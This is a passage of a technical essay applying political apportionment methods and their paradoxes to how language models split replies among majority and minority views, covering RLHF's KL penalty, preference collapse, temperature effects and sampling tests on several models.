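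Small groups benefit much more from upper quota than from lower quota. B's quota is 0.47, so lower quota guarantees it nothing. Upper quota helps B, C, D and E by capping A at nine of the ten replies, which leaves at least one for another group. D'Hondt satisfies lower quota but breaks this cap.

Sainte-Laguë can break either half of the quota rule. Balinski and Young think this hardly matters, because it is extremely unlikely with real American states, and they note that it never happens with three groups or fewer. In the running example, however, Sainte-Laguë breaks the rule for eight of the totals from 1 to 20 replies. It gives A too many replies when the total is from six to nine, and too few when it is from 14 to 17. With nine replies, A's quota is 7.42 and it gets all nine. Divisor methods are more likely to break the quota rule when there is one very large group and several tiny ones,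 and opinion on a question can easily be divided that way even if the populations of American states aren't.

### Losing an output because the list got longer

In 1881 C. W. Seaton, chief clerk of the Census Office, reported to Congress on how largest remainder would allocate House seats under the 1880 census. He had calculated the result for every House size from 275 to 350. Alabama got eight seats in a House of 299 but seven in a House of 300. According to History News Network, Illinois and Texas each gained one. Seaton called this "conclusive proof that the process employed in obtaining it is defective", as Young quotes him. Congress settled on 325 seats, a size at which largest remainder and Sainte-Laguë gave the same result, according to Procaccia's *Apportionment in the 19th Century* (2025).

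The *Alabama paradox* came back after the 1900 census. A report to Congress covered House sizes from 350 to 400. Maine started with three seats, gained a fourth at a House size of 383, lost it at 386, regained it at 387, lost it again at 389, and regained it at 391, keeping it through 400.

The same thing happens with short lists. Suppose 43% of people prefer one answer, 43% another and 14% a third. For ten outputs, the quotas are 4.3, 4.3 and 1.4. Rounding down assigns nine, and the last goes to the 14% group, whose quota has the largest fractional part, giving 4, 4 and 2. For eleven outputs, the quotas are 4.73, 4.73 and 1.54. Rounding down still assigns nine, and the remaining two go to the two large groups, giving 5, 5 and 1. Adding an output takes one away from the smallest group. Procaccia uses almost the same numbers, with populations of 6, 6 and 2.

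This happens because each extra output adds 0.43 to a large group's quota and only 0.14 to the small group's. The large groups' fractions therefore move faster, and from time to time they overtake. Carrying the calculation on to other totals shows how regular this is:

| Total outputs | Quota of the 14% group | Its outputs under largest remainder | Its outputs under Sainte-Laguë |
|---|---|---|---|
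| 3 | 0.42 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 2 | 1 |
| 11 | 1.54 | 1 | 1 |
| 12 | 1.68 | 2 | 2 |
| 17 | 2.38 | 3 | 2 |
| 18 | 2.52 | 2 | 2 |
| 19 | 2.66 | 3 | 3 |

The apportionment literature doesn't discuss lists of answers, so applying this to a model is an extrapolation. If someone asks an assistant for three suggestions, the list includes the 14% group's answer, but if they ask for four, that answer disappears. An operator who changed the default list length from three to four would remove one viewpoint from every such list, although nobody's preferences had changed. The effect is more concrete with reward models. A developer who had trained ten and could afford an eleventh would have to discard one of the small group's two models to keep following the largest remainder method.

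A few test runs might not reveal the problem. In the five-answer running example, for example, no answer loses an output under largest remainder as the total rises from 1 to 20.

Divisor methods can't produce this paradox because they assign outputs in a fixed order, and a longer list just continues that order. In this example, though, that consistency disadvantages the small group. It has one more output under largest remainder than under Sainte-Laguë at 3, 10 and 17 outputs, and it never has fewer anywhere in the table. Largest remainder takes the extra output away at 4, 11 and 18, before Sainte-Laguë has assigned it to the group.

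### Losing an output to a group that is falling behind

In 1900 Virginia had 1,854,184 people and Maine had 694,466. Over the next year Virginia grew by 19,767 (about 1.1%) and Maine by 4,649 (about 0.7%). Gölz and colleagues report that, under the largest remainder method, these changes would have moved a seat from Virginia to Maine.

This case breaks a stricter version of population monotonicity that Balinski and Young use. Under that version, if group i grows relative to group j, i must not lose outputs while j gains them, except where there was a tie. The case doesn't break the version defined above, because both states grew.

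Young gives an example in which largest remainder violates both versions. North Dakota lost population during the 1960s. Had the country used largest remainder and reapportioned in both 1960 and 1961, North Dakota would have gained a seat at the expense of Pennsylvania, which was growing. North Dakota's quota fell from 1.541 to 1.519 and Pennsylvania's from 27.576 to 27.350. Pennsylvania's quota fell because the state was growing more slowly than the country, and because the quota was so large, a small percentage fall took a lot off its fractional part.

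For a model, this corresponds to a refit after preferences have shifted. The figures below are Procaccia's, reinterpreted here as two surveys of users, each used to fill ten places.

| Answer | First survey | Outputs | Second survey | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 145 people | 2 | 147 people | 1 |
| Q | 340 people | 3 | 338 people | 4 |
| R | 515 people | 5 | 465 people | 5 |

P lost half its outputs despite gaining two supporters, while Q gained an output despite losing two supporters. This happened mainly because R lost 50 supporters, which raised the other two quotas, and Q's fraction rose faster than P's.

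This fault looks milder in percentages than in numbers of people. P's share rose from 14.5% to 15.5% and Q's from 34.0% to 35.6%. With a fixed number of outputs, largest remainder never moves an output from an answer whose share rose to one whose share fell. Such a move would require both quotas to stay between the same whole numbers as before. The first answer's fraction, already at least as large as the second's, would then have risen while the second's fell, so the first answer would keep its output. An operator who watches only percentages will therefore see, at worst, an answer lose an output to one that has grown by a smaller factor.

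A simpler demand is that a group whose share rises never loses an output, whatever happens to the other groups. Balinski and Young prove that no method can meet this demand with three or more groups, unless the number of outputs is zero or equals the number of groups. For example, with one output and three equal groups, any of the three could win the output, so any group with more than a third of the people would have to win it too. But two groups can each have more than a third, and there is only one output.

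It is unfair to demand that an answer never lose a reply when its share rises. If there is only one reply to allocate, and one answer rises from 34% to 36% while a rival rises from 33% to 40%, the rival should get the reply. Population monotonicity therefore compares groups in pairs.

### A new answer that disturbs the old ones

Oklahoma joined the Union in 1907. Its population entitled it to about five seats, so Congress gave it five and enlarged the House from 386 to 391. The other states' seats should not have changed. But rerunning largest remainder, with the 1900 census for the other states, lowered New York's quota from 37.606 to 37.589 and Maine's from 3.595 to 3.594. New York's fraction fell just below Maine's, so a seat would have moved from New York to Maine, an effect known as the *new states paradox*.

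*Brand new state, Brand new state, gonna treat you great*, which gives these quotas, says that New York actually lost the seat. But the U.S. House of Representatives' *Congressional Apportionment* lists 37 seats for New York, 10 for Virginia and 4 for Maine after the 1900 census, so New York never had a 38th seat to lose, and Maine already had its fourth. Largest remainder would have given Maine only three of 386 seats, so Congress can't have been following it. The Oklahoma and Virginia cases still count against the method, but both were calculations, and no state lost a representative because of them.

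Under the principle Balinski and Young call *uniformity*, the way two groups split a given number of outputs should depend only on those two groups. Every divisor method satisfies this principle, because the order in which two groups receive outputs depends only on their own sizes.

Procaccia also gives a small example of this paradox. The groups again have 145, 340 and 515 people, and largest remainder gives them 2, 3 and 5 of the ten outputs. When a fourth group of 260 people and three more outputs are added, the new group gets three outputs, but the first group loses one to the second, leaving the original groups with 1, 4 and 5.

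In a model, this would happen when an operator adds a new answer option and lengthens the list to make room for it. One output then moves from one older answer to another, though neither answer has gained or lost a supporter. This analogy is looser than the other two, because a new option usually draws supporters away from existing ones and the list often stays the same length, so some reshuffling is right. It is a fault only when an output moves between two answers and neither their supporters nor their combined number of outputs has changed. To test for this, an operator could divide the two answers' combined outputs again between those two alone and check whether the split is the same.

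### Why the demands conflict

Divisor methods avoid all three paradoxes but break the quota rule, while largest remainder keeps the quota rule but is subject to all three paradoxes. Balinski and Young proved that no method can satisfy both the quota rule and population monotonicity when there are at least four groups and at least three more outputs than groups.

Their proof and later versions all assumed, among other things, that a larger group never gets fewer outputs than a smaller one. Gölz and colleagues wanted to know whether lotteries could get around the theorem. A lottery has to let small groups win sometimes, so they looked for a proof without that assumption and found one with five groups and ten outputs.

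The proof starts from almost exactly the running example, with 824 people in A and 44 in each of the other four groups. It compares this with two other situations, one where E has grown and one where B and C have shrunk. The paper numbers the groups, but the letters here are those of the running example.

| Group | Size at the start | Quota | Size when E has grown | Quota | Size when B and C have shrunk | Quota |
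|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 824 | 8.24 | 824 | 6.99 | 824 | 9.02 |
| B | 44 | 0.44 | 44 | 0.37 | 1 | 0.01 |
| C | 44 | 0.44 | 44 | 0.37 | 1 | 0.01 |
| D | 44 | 0.44 | 44 | 0.37 | 44 | 0.48 |
| E | 44 | 0.44 | 222 | 1.88 | 44 | 0.48 |

Suppose a method always obeys the quota rule. At the start it must give A either eight outputs or nine.

If it gives A nine, the tenth goes to one of the equally sized small groups, say E. If E then grows to 222, A's quota drops to 6.99, so A can have at most seven outputs and E at most two. At least one of the ten must therefore go to B, C or D, which had none before. A has lost outputs and one of those three has gained one although neither has changed size, which population monotonicity forbids.

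If it gives A eight, the other two outputs go to two different small groups, here called D and E, since no small group may have more than one. If B and C then shrink to one person each, A's quota rises to 9.02, so A must have at least nine outputs. At most one is left, so D or E loses the output it had. Again, one group has gained and another has lost, although neither changed in size.

A method that obeys the quota rule has only two options, and both break population monotonicity. The proof doesn't depend on how a method calculates its results, so it also covers methods not yet invented. It also works for the version of population monotonicity that compares ratios, because in each case the two groups that trade an output keep exactly the same ratio.

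The quota rule ties A's outputs to A's share of the total population, which changes whenever any group grows or shrinks. But population monotonicity compares A with only one other group at a time, and a third group's growth doesn't alter that comparison.

Real methods fail where the proof shows they must. Largest remainder gives A eight outputs at the start and nine after B and C shrink, so D or E loses its output. Sainte-Laguë gives A nine at the start, then eight when E grows and gets two. This takes nothing from an unchanged group to benefit another, but eight is too many for A's quota of 6.99.

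### What to give up when the outputs are answers

House monotonicity is weaker than population monotonicity, and it can coexist with the quota rule. Balinski and Young's *quota method* satisfies both by handing out outputs one at a time by D'Hondt's rule, skipping any group that would go above its upper quota. For ten replies in the running example, it gives A nine and B one.

However, the quota method shares much of D'Hondt's bias toward large groups. *A Mathematical Analysis of an Election System Proposed by Gottlob Frege* calls it "notoriously biased against small parties". With shares of 43%, 43% and 14%, the smallest group first appears at the seventh item under both the quota method and D'Hondt, but at the fifth under Sainte-Laguë. The quota method also has a population paradox. In an example with four states and 13 seats, one state gains six people and loses a seat, even though the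 other states' populations stay the same.

| Method | Lower quota | Upper quota | House monotone | Population monotone | Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D'Hondt | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Sainte-Laguë | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Huntington–Hill | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Adams | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Largest remainder | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Quota method | yes | yes | yes | no | no |

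Balinski and Young would give up the quota rule. They argue that it isn't really compatible with proportionality, because being off by one output matters far more to a small group than to a large one. The running example with 14 replies fits their argument. Sainte-Laguë gives A ten replies and each small group one, although A's quota is 11.54 and lower quota requires at least eleven. Breaking the rule looks better here, because it leaves A 13% short of its quota, while giving A an eleventh reply would leave one of the small groups with nothing.

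The argument is weaker when the breach favours the majority. With nine replies, Sainte-Laguë gives all nine to A and none to the other four groups, which are due 1.58 replies between them. None of the four has a strong complaint on its own, since a single reply would give even the largest 2.4 times its quota. Together they do have a strong complaint, because Sainte-Laguë would give them two of the nine replies if they counted as one group. American states don't normally merge, but whether four minority answers count as four groups or one may depend on how somebody sorted the replies.

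One seat too many also matters more when there are few to allocate. It is about 0.2% of a House of 435 but 10% of a list of ten, where it may take the only place a minority answer was going to get. The paradoxes are also less visible than they were in Congress, where members could compare tables for every House size. Someone who asks for ten suggestions doesn't see the list of eleven. So for a list of fixed length that a system produces once, it seems reasonable to reverse Balinski and Young's judgement, keep the quota rule and accept the paradoxes. Largest remainder does that without a bias toward large groups.

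Consistency between successive allocations matters more when outputs have to last. If an interface has a button for one more suggestion, it can't take back an answer the reader has already seen. A developer who adds reward models one by one doesn't want to discard finished ones, and an operator who refits every month may have to explain why an answer dropped out just after gaining supporters. The first two cases require a method that is at least house monotone, which rules out largest remainder. Only divisor methods also prevent the monthly problem, and among them Balinski and Young's results favour Sainte-Laguë. It is the only divisor method that is *near quota*, meaning that moving an output between two groups can never bring both closer to their quotas.

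## Does preference training round toward the majority?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has no target based on the groups' shares, so any tilt toward the majority must come from the objective it maximizes. RLHF does tilt toward the majority, and in common settings the tilt is far larger than D'Hondt's.

### Maximizing reward alone

Suppose a question has two possible replies, Yes and No, and the developer maximizes the average reward without a KL penalty. The average is

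π(Yes) × r(Yes) + π(No) × r(No).

A policy's expected reward is the average score of its replies, weighted by how often it gives each one, so the the policy with the highest expected reward always gives the higher-scoring reply. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with an example in which people prefer Yes to No in 51% of comparisons. A reward model that fits those comparisons perfectly scores Yes only 0.04 higher than No, yet the trained model never answers No.

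Under D'Hondt, a group's divisor rises with each output it receives, so smaller groups eventually receive some. Reward maximization in effect keeps every group's divisor at one, so the 51% group gets every output, no matter how many it has already received.

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* uses an even closer split, with shares of 1/2 + ε and 1/2 − ε, where ε can be arbitrarily small. When ε moves from just below zero to just above, the policy switches from always giving one reply to always giving the other. If two people in a survey of 1,000 change their minds, support for Yes can rise from 499 to 501, and every answer the system gives then changes. Any of the classical apportionment methods would change only two replies out of 1,000.

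### The top score can go to a compromise

With three or more replies, the one a reward model scores highest need not be the majority's favourite. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that Bradley–Terry reward models rank replies by their *Borda count*. A reply's Borda count is the fraction of people who prefer it to another reply, averaged over all the other replies. The theorem assumes unlimited data, in which annotators compare every pair equally often, and a reward model that can give any reply any score.

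Fitting adjusts the scores until each reply's predicted win rate, averaged over its opponents, matches its actual one. A reply with a higher score has a higher predicted win rate, so the scores must rank the replies in the same order as their actual average win rates.

Suppose 60% of people rank a full ban on phones in schools first, a ban during lessons second, and no ban third. The other 40% rank a ban during lessons first, no ban second, and a full ban third.

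| Reply | Against full ban | Against lessons only | Against no ban | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full ban | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Lessons only | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| No ban | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

"Lessons only" has the highest Borda count, so a model that maximizes reward always recommends it, although 60% of people would prefer a full ban. The fitted scores imply that 58% prefer "lessons only" to a full ban, but only 40% do.

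A compromise that nobody ranks last may well be a good answer, but it wins here only because annotators also saw "no ban", which is nobody's first choice. Without that reply, the full ban wins 60 to 40. So whoever chooses the replies to compare has some control over the result. With m replies, an answer wins whatever people's lower choices are if more than (m − 1)/m of people put it first. For five replies that is 80%, so A, with 82.4%, is certain to win the running example.

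Borda also ignores how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families. Most users prefer other content to information about Pell Grants, a US aid program for low-income students, so training removes that information. This slightly helps most users and badly hurts those who need the grant. Apportionment also ignores how much people care, but if 20% of users wanted the information, a proportional rule would include it in a fifth of the replies.

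*Nash learning from human feedback* drops the single score. It treats training as a game in which two policies each produce a reply and a random member of the population picks the better one. The developer looks for a policy that no other policy can beat more than half the time. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* equates this approach with a voting rule called *maximal lotteries*. It equates RLHF without a penalty with the *maximal Borda rule*, which gives all the probability to the reply with the highest Borda count.

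If one reply beats every other in head-to-head votes, maximal lotteries also gives it all the probability. It would always answer "full ban" in the school example and A in the running example. It randomizes only when no reply beats all the others, and even then the probabilities can be far from the groups' shares. Suppose 45% of people rank three replies P, Q, R, 30% rank them Q, R, P, and 25% rank them R, P, Q. Then P beats Q by 40 percentage points, Q beats R by 50, and R beats P by 10. The unbeatable mixture is 50% P, 10% Q and 40% R. More people rank Q first than R, but the mixture gives Q a quarter as often as R.

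### What the KL penalty changes

In practice, developers do include the penalty for moving away from the starting model, usually called the *reference model*. Halpern and colleagues write the penalty's weight as 1/β, but most papers on this question write it as β. The rest of this discussion follows them, so a small β means a weak penalty. For one prompt, the objective is

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π_ref(y)).

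*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) solves this in a few lines. The probabilities must add up to one, so the paper adds the term λ(Σ π(y) − 1) and sets the derivative for each reply to zero:

r(y) − β (log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) + 1) + λ = 0.

Solving for π(y) gives

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β).

The trained model's probability for a reply is therefore the reference model's probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, then rescaled so that the probabilities of all replies add up to one. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular method that doesn't use a separate reward model, is designed to reach the same solution.

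Now suppose a fraction p of people prefer Yes to No. Under Bradley–Terry, the best-fitting gap in reward is log(p/(1 − p)), so

odds of Yes = (reference odds of Yes) × (p/(1 − p))^(1/β).

Training raises the preference odds to the power 1/β. If the reference model is neutral between Yes and No, this gives the following results:

| People who prefer Yes | β = 2 | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
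|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 50.5% | 51% | 52.0% | 59.9% | 98.2% |
| 60% | 55.1% | 60% | 69.2% | 98.3% | over 99.99% |
| 70% | 60.4% | 70% | 84.5% | 99.98% | over 99.99% |
| 82.4% | 68.4% | 82.4% | 95.6% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

Only β = 1 reproduces the shares. Higher values give the minority more than its share, and lower values give it less. At β = 0.1, a 30% minority gets about one reply in 4,800. A near tie is distorted less, and a 51% majority gets only 60% of the replies at that setting.

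### Why this isn't D'Hondt

With few replies, this distortion can look like D'Hondt's. Suppose the reward scores in the running example would reproduce all five shares exactly at β = 1 with a neutral reference. Lowering β to 0.5 squares the shares before rescaling them, which raises A from 82.4% to 98.9%. These are A's gains above its quota, on average for the trained model:

| Replies | D'Hondt | Trained model, β = 0.5 | Winner-take-all |
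|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | +1.76 | +1.65 | +1.76 |
| 100 | +1.6 | +16.5 | +17.6 |
| 1,000 | 0 | +165 | +176 |

The trained model's gain grows with the number of replies, as it does under winner-take-all. It therefore isn't a rounding error, and giving more replies won't fix it. This objective matches no classical method, though it approaches winner-take-all as β approaches zero.

Preference training can give a smaller group a larger share of the output than a bigger group, which D'Hondt never does with seats. If 70% of people prefer Yes but the reference model says Yes only 10% of the time, the trained model says Yes 21% of the time at β = 1, 38% at β = 0.5 and 99.8% at β = 0.1. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for the value of β at which two replies become equally likely, which is about 0.39 here. A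 β of about 0.28 would give 70%, but only for this question, because another question would have different reference odds. A single β can't make a model proportional in general unless the reference model is neutral.

### Temperature adds another power

When the software draws a reply, it usually applies a setting called *temperature*. At temperature T, it raises the probability of each possible next token to the power 1/T and rescales. For a one-word answer, this raises the model's odds to the power 1/T. With a neutral reference, training has already raised the preference odds to the power 1/β, so the combined power is 1/(βT). A 70% share becomes 84.5% with β = 0.5 and temperature 1, or with β = 1 and temperature 0.5. With β = 0.5 and temperature 2, the two effects cancel and the share stays at 70%.

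As the temperature approaches zero, the software always picks the most likely token. Even a model whose probabilities matched the population perfectly would then give the same answer every time.

For longer replies, this is only approximate, because temperature acts on individual tokens rather than whole answers. Suppose a model would answer Yes 60% of the time, split evenly among three opening words, and No 40% of the time, always with one opening word. At temperature 0.5, 57% of the replies are No, and near zero, nearly all are. Low temperature favours the most common wording, which may not belong to the most common answer. The KL penalty doesn't have this problem if every wording of an answer gets the same reward, because training then multiplies the probability of each wording by the same factor.

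### Preference collapse and preference matching

Xiao and colleagues introduced the term *preference collapse* for cases in which minority preferences have almost no effect on a trained model's outputs. They attribute it mainly to the reference model. If the reference model gives one of two replies almost no probability, multiplying that probability by the reward factor still leaves it near zero, even when the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly.

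To see how common such one-sided cases are, Xiao and colleagues had Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, two small open models from Meta, produce two replies to each prompt in a dataset. The reference model's probability for one reply relative to the other was very often close to 0 or 1, while the reward model's preferences were spread much more evenly. The researchers suspect that length explains part of this, since a reply's probability shrinks quickly as the reply gets longer.

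If so, the result is weaker evidence about opinions than it appears. A long reply in favour of Yes may be far less likely than a short one in favour of No because there are many more ways to write a long reply. Whether a minority view survives depends on the total probability of all the replies that express it, which a comparison of two texts doesn't measure.

Halpern and colleagues now use the term more broadly, for the way stronger optimization concentrates probability on a few high-reward outputs and amplifies majority views. The β = 0.1 column in the table above is an example. Xiao and colleagues also cover this case in an appendix, noting that at β = 0.1 a preference above 70% becomes a probability above 99%.

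Their remedy, *preference matching*, replaces the KL penalty with a bonus of −log π(y) for each reply. Averaged over replies, this is the policy's entropy, a standard measure of how spread out a distribution is. The same derivation as before then gives

π(y) ∝ exp(r(y)).

The reference model drops out of the formula and the power is exactly 1, so a 70/30 split among people becomes a 70/30 split in replies. Xiao and colleagues also prove that this is the only bonus of its kind that does this, apart from versions with added terms that don't affect the solution.

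*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) points out that the KL penalty rewards both entropy and replies that are likely under the reference model. Because a single weight, β, controls both, a developer who wants less influence from the reference model must also accept less diversity. If entropy instead has weight a and the reference term has weight b, the solution becomes π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(b/a) × exp(r(y)/a). Standard training sets both weights to β, while preference matching sets a to 1 and b to 0.

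However, the reference model also keeps the text readable, and removing it entirely made the output much worse. Without it, the policy is proportional to exp(r(y)), which gives some probability to every possible string of tokens, and almost all of those strings are nonsense. On OPT-1.3B, perplexity, a measure of how improbable each token is on average, rose from about 7 under standard RLHF to 2,344. One reply from the Llama model repeated the word "thank" over and over.

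Xiao and colleagues therefore use the entropy bonus only for replies that the reference model finds likely enough, and keep a KL penalty for the rest. They measure success by the KL divergence between the trained model's preferences and the reward model's, over pairs of replies. Zero would be a perfect match. The table gives the result at the best threshold they tried for each setting:

| Model | β | Standard RLHF | Preference matching |
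|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 1 | 2.23 | 1.57 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.1 | 1.53 | 1.33 |
| OPT-1.3B | 1 | 1.17 | 0.89 |
| OPT-1.3B | 0.1 | 1.16 | 0.68 |

The headline improvements of 29% and 41% are from the first and last rows. For Llama at β = 0.1, the improvement is only 13%. Even a score of 1.57 is far from a match, since a model would get about that score if it were certain of a reply to which the reward model gave a 21% chance.

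The experiments also treat the learned reward divided by β as the true reward. At β = 0.1, this raises the reward model's odds to the tenth power, so the target is already the sharpened distribution, and the OPT result of 0.68 doesn't mean that the model came close to the annotators' shares. The text also didn't become more varied overall. For Llama at β = 1, entropy fell from 1.05 to 0.79, while the average reply grew from 108 tokens to 254. The results support the direction the theory predicts, but they don't show that a minority of people got its share of replies.

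### Is the objective at fault, or the training?

Researchers now mostly agree that training reduces diversity but disagree about why. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the optimum of the training objective is often single-peaked, so better optimization, more data and more computing power won't help. If two replies are equally likely under the reference model and their rewards differ by 0.1, then at β = 0.001, which they describe as commonly used, the higher-reward reply becomes more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. Under Bradley–Terry, a gap of 0.1 means that people prefer that reply only 52.5% of the time. *Diverse Preference Learning* proves that both RLHF and DPO can amplify majority preferences by several orders of magnitude.

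*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) seems to contradict this, because it proves that KL penalties prevent collapse. But in that paper, preventing collapse only means that every reply with a nonzero probability under the reference model keeps a nonzero probability. Even one in 10⁴³ would count, which is too low for any user to ever see the reply.

When two replies have equal rewards, the optimum keeps the reference model's odds between them at every β. GX-Chen and colleagues tested this by training a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to output 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. Across a range of β values, all but one of the ordinary training runs produced a model that gave only one answer, usually 1, which the reference model already favoured.

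This result doesn't quite fit their explanation. The optimal model should still have produced some 2s, in the reference model's proportion, and could never have produced more 2s than 1s if the reference model produced more 1s. Something in the training process must have pushed the model further than the objective required.

Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026) offer one possible explanation in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*. They argue that reinforcement learning implicitly approaches its target in a "mode-seeking" way, settling on some likely regions and neglecting others. GX-Chen and colleagues argue instead that this happens when a model is too simple to represent the target, and that a flexible model can reach it with or without a mode-seeking approach. They also changed the reward so that both numbers were equally likely at the optimum, and many runs then kept both in nearly equal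 amounts. So the target clearly matters, even if it isn't the whole explanation. But their fix gives every good enough reply the same probability, which would give each of the five answers in the running example 20%.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) connects the two explanations. Under idealized training without a penalty, the log odds between two outcomes change at a rate set by their difference in reward. Longer training then has the same effect as a smaller β, and the paper concludes that a KL penalty only opposes the pressure toward the higher-reward outcome and needs careful tuning. Xiao and colleagues say that stopping early also reduces the bias, but that training still moves the model toward a biased target.

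Measuring the KL divergence in the opposite direction, from the reference model to the trained one, helps the minority somewhat. GX-Chen and colleagues also solve this version of the problem, in which the reward no longer appears in an exponential. For a 70/30 split with a neutral reference and β = 0.1, their formula gives the minority 5.6% of the replies, which is far more than the 0.02% it gets under the usual penalty but less than a fifth of its 30% share.

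### What β can't tell us

A model trained with a given β raises people's preference odds to the power 1/β only if the reward gaps equal the log-odds of those preferences. A β of 0.1 in a technical report is therefore not enough to conclude that the model raises the odds to the tenth power. The solution depends only on r(y)/β, so multiplying both the rewards and β by ten changes nothing. For a 70/30 split, the gap should be 0.85. If a poorly fitted reward model has a gap of 0.085, then β = 0.1 gives 70%. If the reward model overfits and exaggerates the gap, even β = 1 is too low to preserve the split. Xiao and colleagues accept that β may partly correct the scale of an imperfect reward model. GX-Chen and colleagues' β of 0.001 also comes partly from tasks with right and wrong answers, where the reward is 1 or 0 and doesn't measure anyone's preferences.

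The more difficult problem is that a 70/30 split in comparisons need not mean that 70% of people prefer Yes. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, model each annotator as having their own preferences and also some random noise in each judgment. Pooling the data averages over both, so very different populations can produce the same numbers:

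| People who really prefer Yes | How often each judgment is wrong | Comparisons won by Yes |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | never | 70% |
| 90% | 25% of the time | 70% |
| 100% | 30% of the time | 70% |

A reward model fitted to any of these populations learns the same gap. At β = 1 with a neutral reference, the trained model answers No 30% of the time. That is the correct rate for the top row, three times the correct rate for the middle row, and wrong for the bottom row, where nobody prefers No. A β of about 0.39 would give the correct rate for the middle row. Some sharpening can therefore correct for noise, and only sharpening beyond that amount is majority bias.

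An error rate of 25% is plausible. Two annotators with identical preferences who each erred that often would agree 62.5% of the time, close to the bottom of the 63% to 77% range reported for real annotators. Siththaranjan and colleagues' alternative reward model estimates a range of scores for each reply, which can reveal conflicting judgments among annotators. But they deliberately treat noise and real disagreement as the same kind of hidden information, so their framework doesn't separate the two. Asking the same people the same question twice would help, because random mistakes would often change between the two answers and settled preferences mostly wouldn't.

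## What shares do current models actually give?

Comparison data mix real disagreement with noise, so it is hard to say what shares a model trained on them should give. One test avoids this problem by stating the shares in the prompt. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) told GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, to choose between options with given probabilities, such as 70% for A and 30% for B. They made 200 separate calls for each set of shares at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged.

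| Shares stated in the prompt | Shares of GPT-4o's 200 answers |
|---|---|
| 70%, 30% | 100%, 0% |
| 50%, 50% | 100%, 0% |
| 50%, 30%, 20% | 98%, 2%, 1% |
| 40%, 30%, 15%, 10%, 5% | 100%, 0%, 0%, 0%, 0% |

For a total of 200 answers, the quotas are whole numbers, so every classical apportionment method would match the left-hand column exactly. GPT-4o's answers are almost exactly what winner-take-all would give.

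When the researchers swapped the first pair of shares, so that A had 30% and B had 70%, all 200 answers switched from A to B. So the prompt did affect the answer, but every answer was the option with the larger share. The 50/50 row needs another explanation, because neither option has a majority, and idealized preference training, which raises shares to a power, leaves equal shares equal.

A higher temperature can't fix this. With the 70/30 instruction, GPT-4o's odds in favour of A were about 2.5 million to one. Bringing them to 70/30 would take a temperature of about 17, but OpenAI's interface allows at most 2. Without any stated shares, the odds were only about 665 to one, so telling the model to choose B 30% of the time made B less likely.

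Jang, Kim and Lee repeated the test on five other models. For the 70/30 target, the most common answer made up 77% of the answers from GPT-5.4, 83% from Llama 3.3 70B, 99% from both Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2, and 100% from Claude Sonnet 4.5, so not every model collapses completely. No single power fits GPT-5.4's answers either. If its most common answer was always the one with the largest stated share, its 77% for the 70/30 target implies a power of about 1.4. For the 50/30/20 target, it gave one answer 94.5% of the time, which implies a power of about 5.7.

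### Lists come much closer

GPT-4o did far better when it could give several answers in one reply. In lists of 20 choices, it came within a total variation distance of 0.05 of all five targets the researchers tried. Shorter lists give some idea of how it rounds. The target in the next table is 50% for one option, 20% for another and 10% for each of three more. The second column shows the errors Jang, Kim and Lee report. The other columns come from applying apportionment methods to the same shares, a comparison the researchers don't make.

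| Items in the list | GPT-4o's error | Sainte-Laguë or largest remainder | D'Hondt | Winner-take-all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

With two places to fill, D'Hondt gives both to the 50% option, while Sainte-Laguë gives one to the 20% option. GPT-4o's error matches Sainte-Laguë's. Its lists may still have differed from Sainte-Laguë's, since each figure pools 40 lists and the lists for some other targets clearly varied. Even so, within a single reply GPT-4o seems to round about as well as the better apportionment methods.

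The difference between lists and separate calls makes sense, because each item in a list can depend on the items before it. A separate call has no record of earlier answers, so the overall shares can only be right if the probabilities in each call are right. GPT-4o also wrote the 20-item lists in nearly the same order every time, so they weren't random draws.

### Describing opinion and sampling it

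When a model is asked to reproduce real opinions, the prompt doesn't include the shares. Jang, Kim and Lee tested two ways of getting GPT-4o to reproduce the American public's answers to 100 questions from OpinionQA, a dataset built from Pew Research Center surveys. In one, they described 100 different people to the model, asked it to answer as each of them, and pooled the answers. In the other, they asked in a single call what percentage of the public would choose each option. The stated percentages were closer to the survey results, with an average total variation distance of 0.22, compared with 0.46 for the pooled answers.

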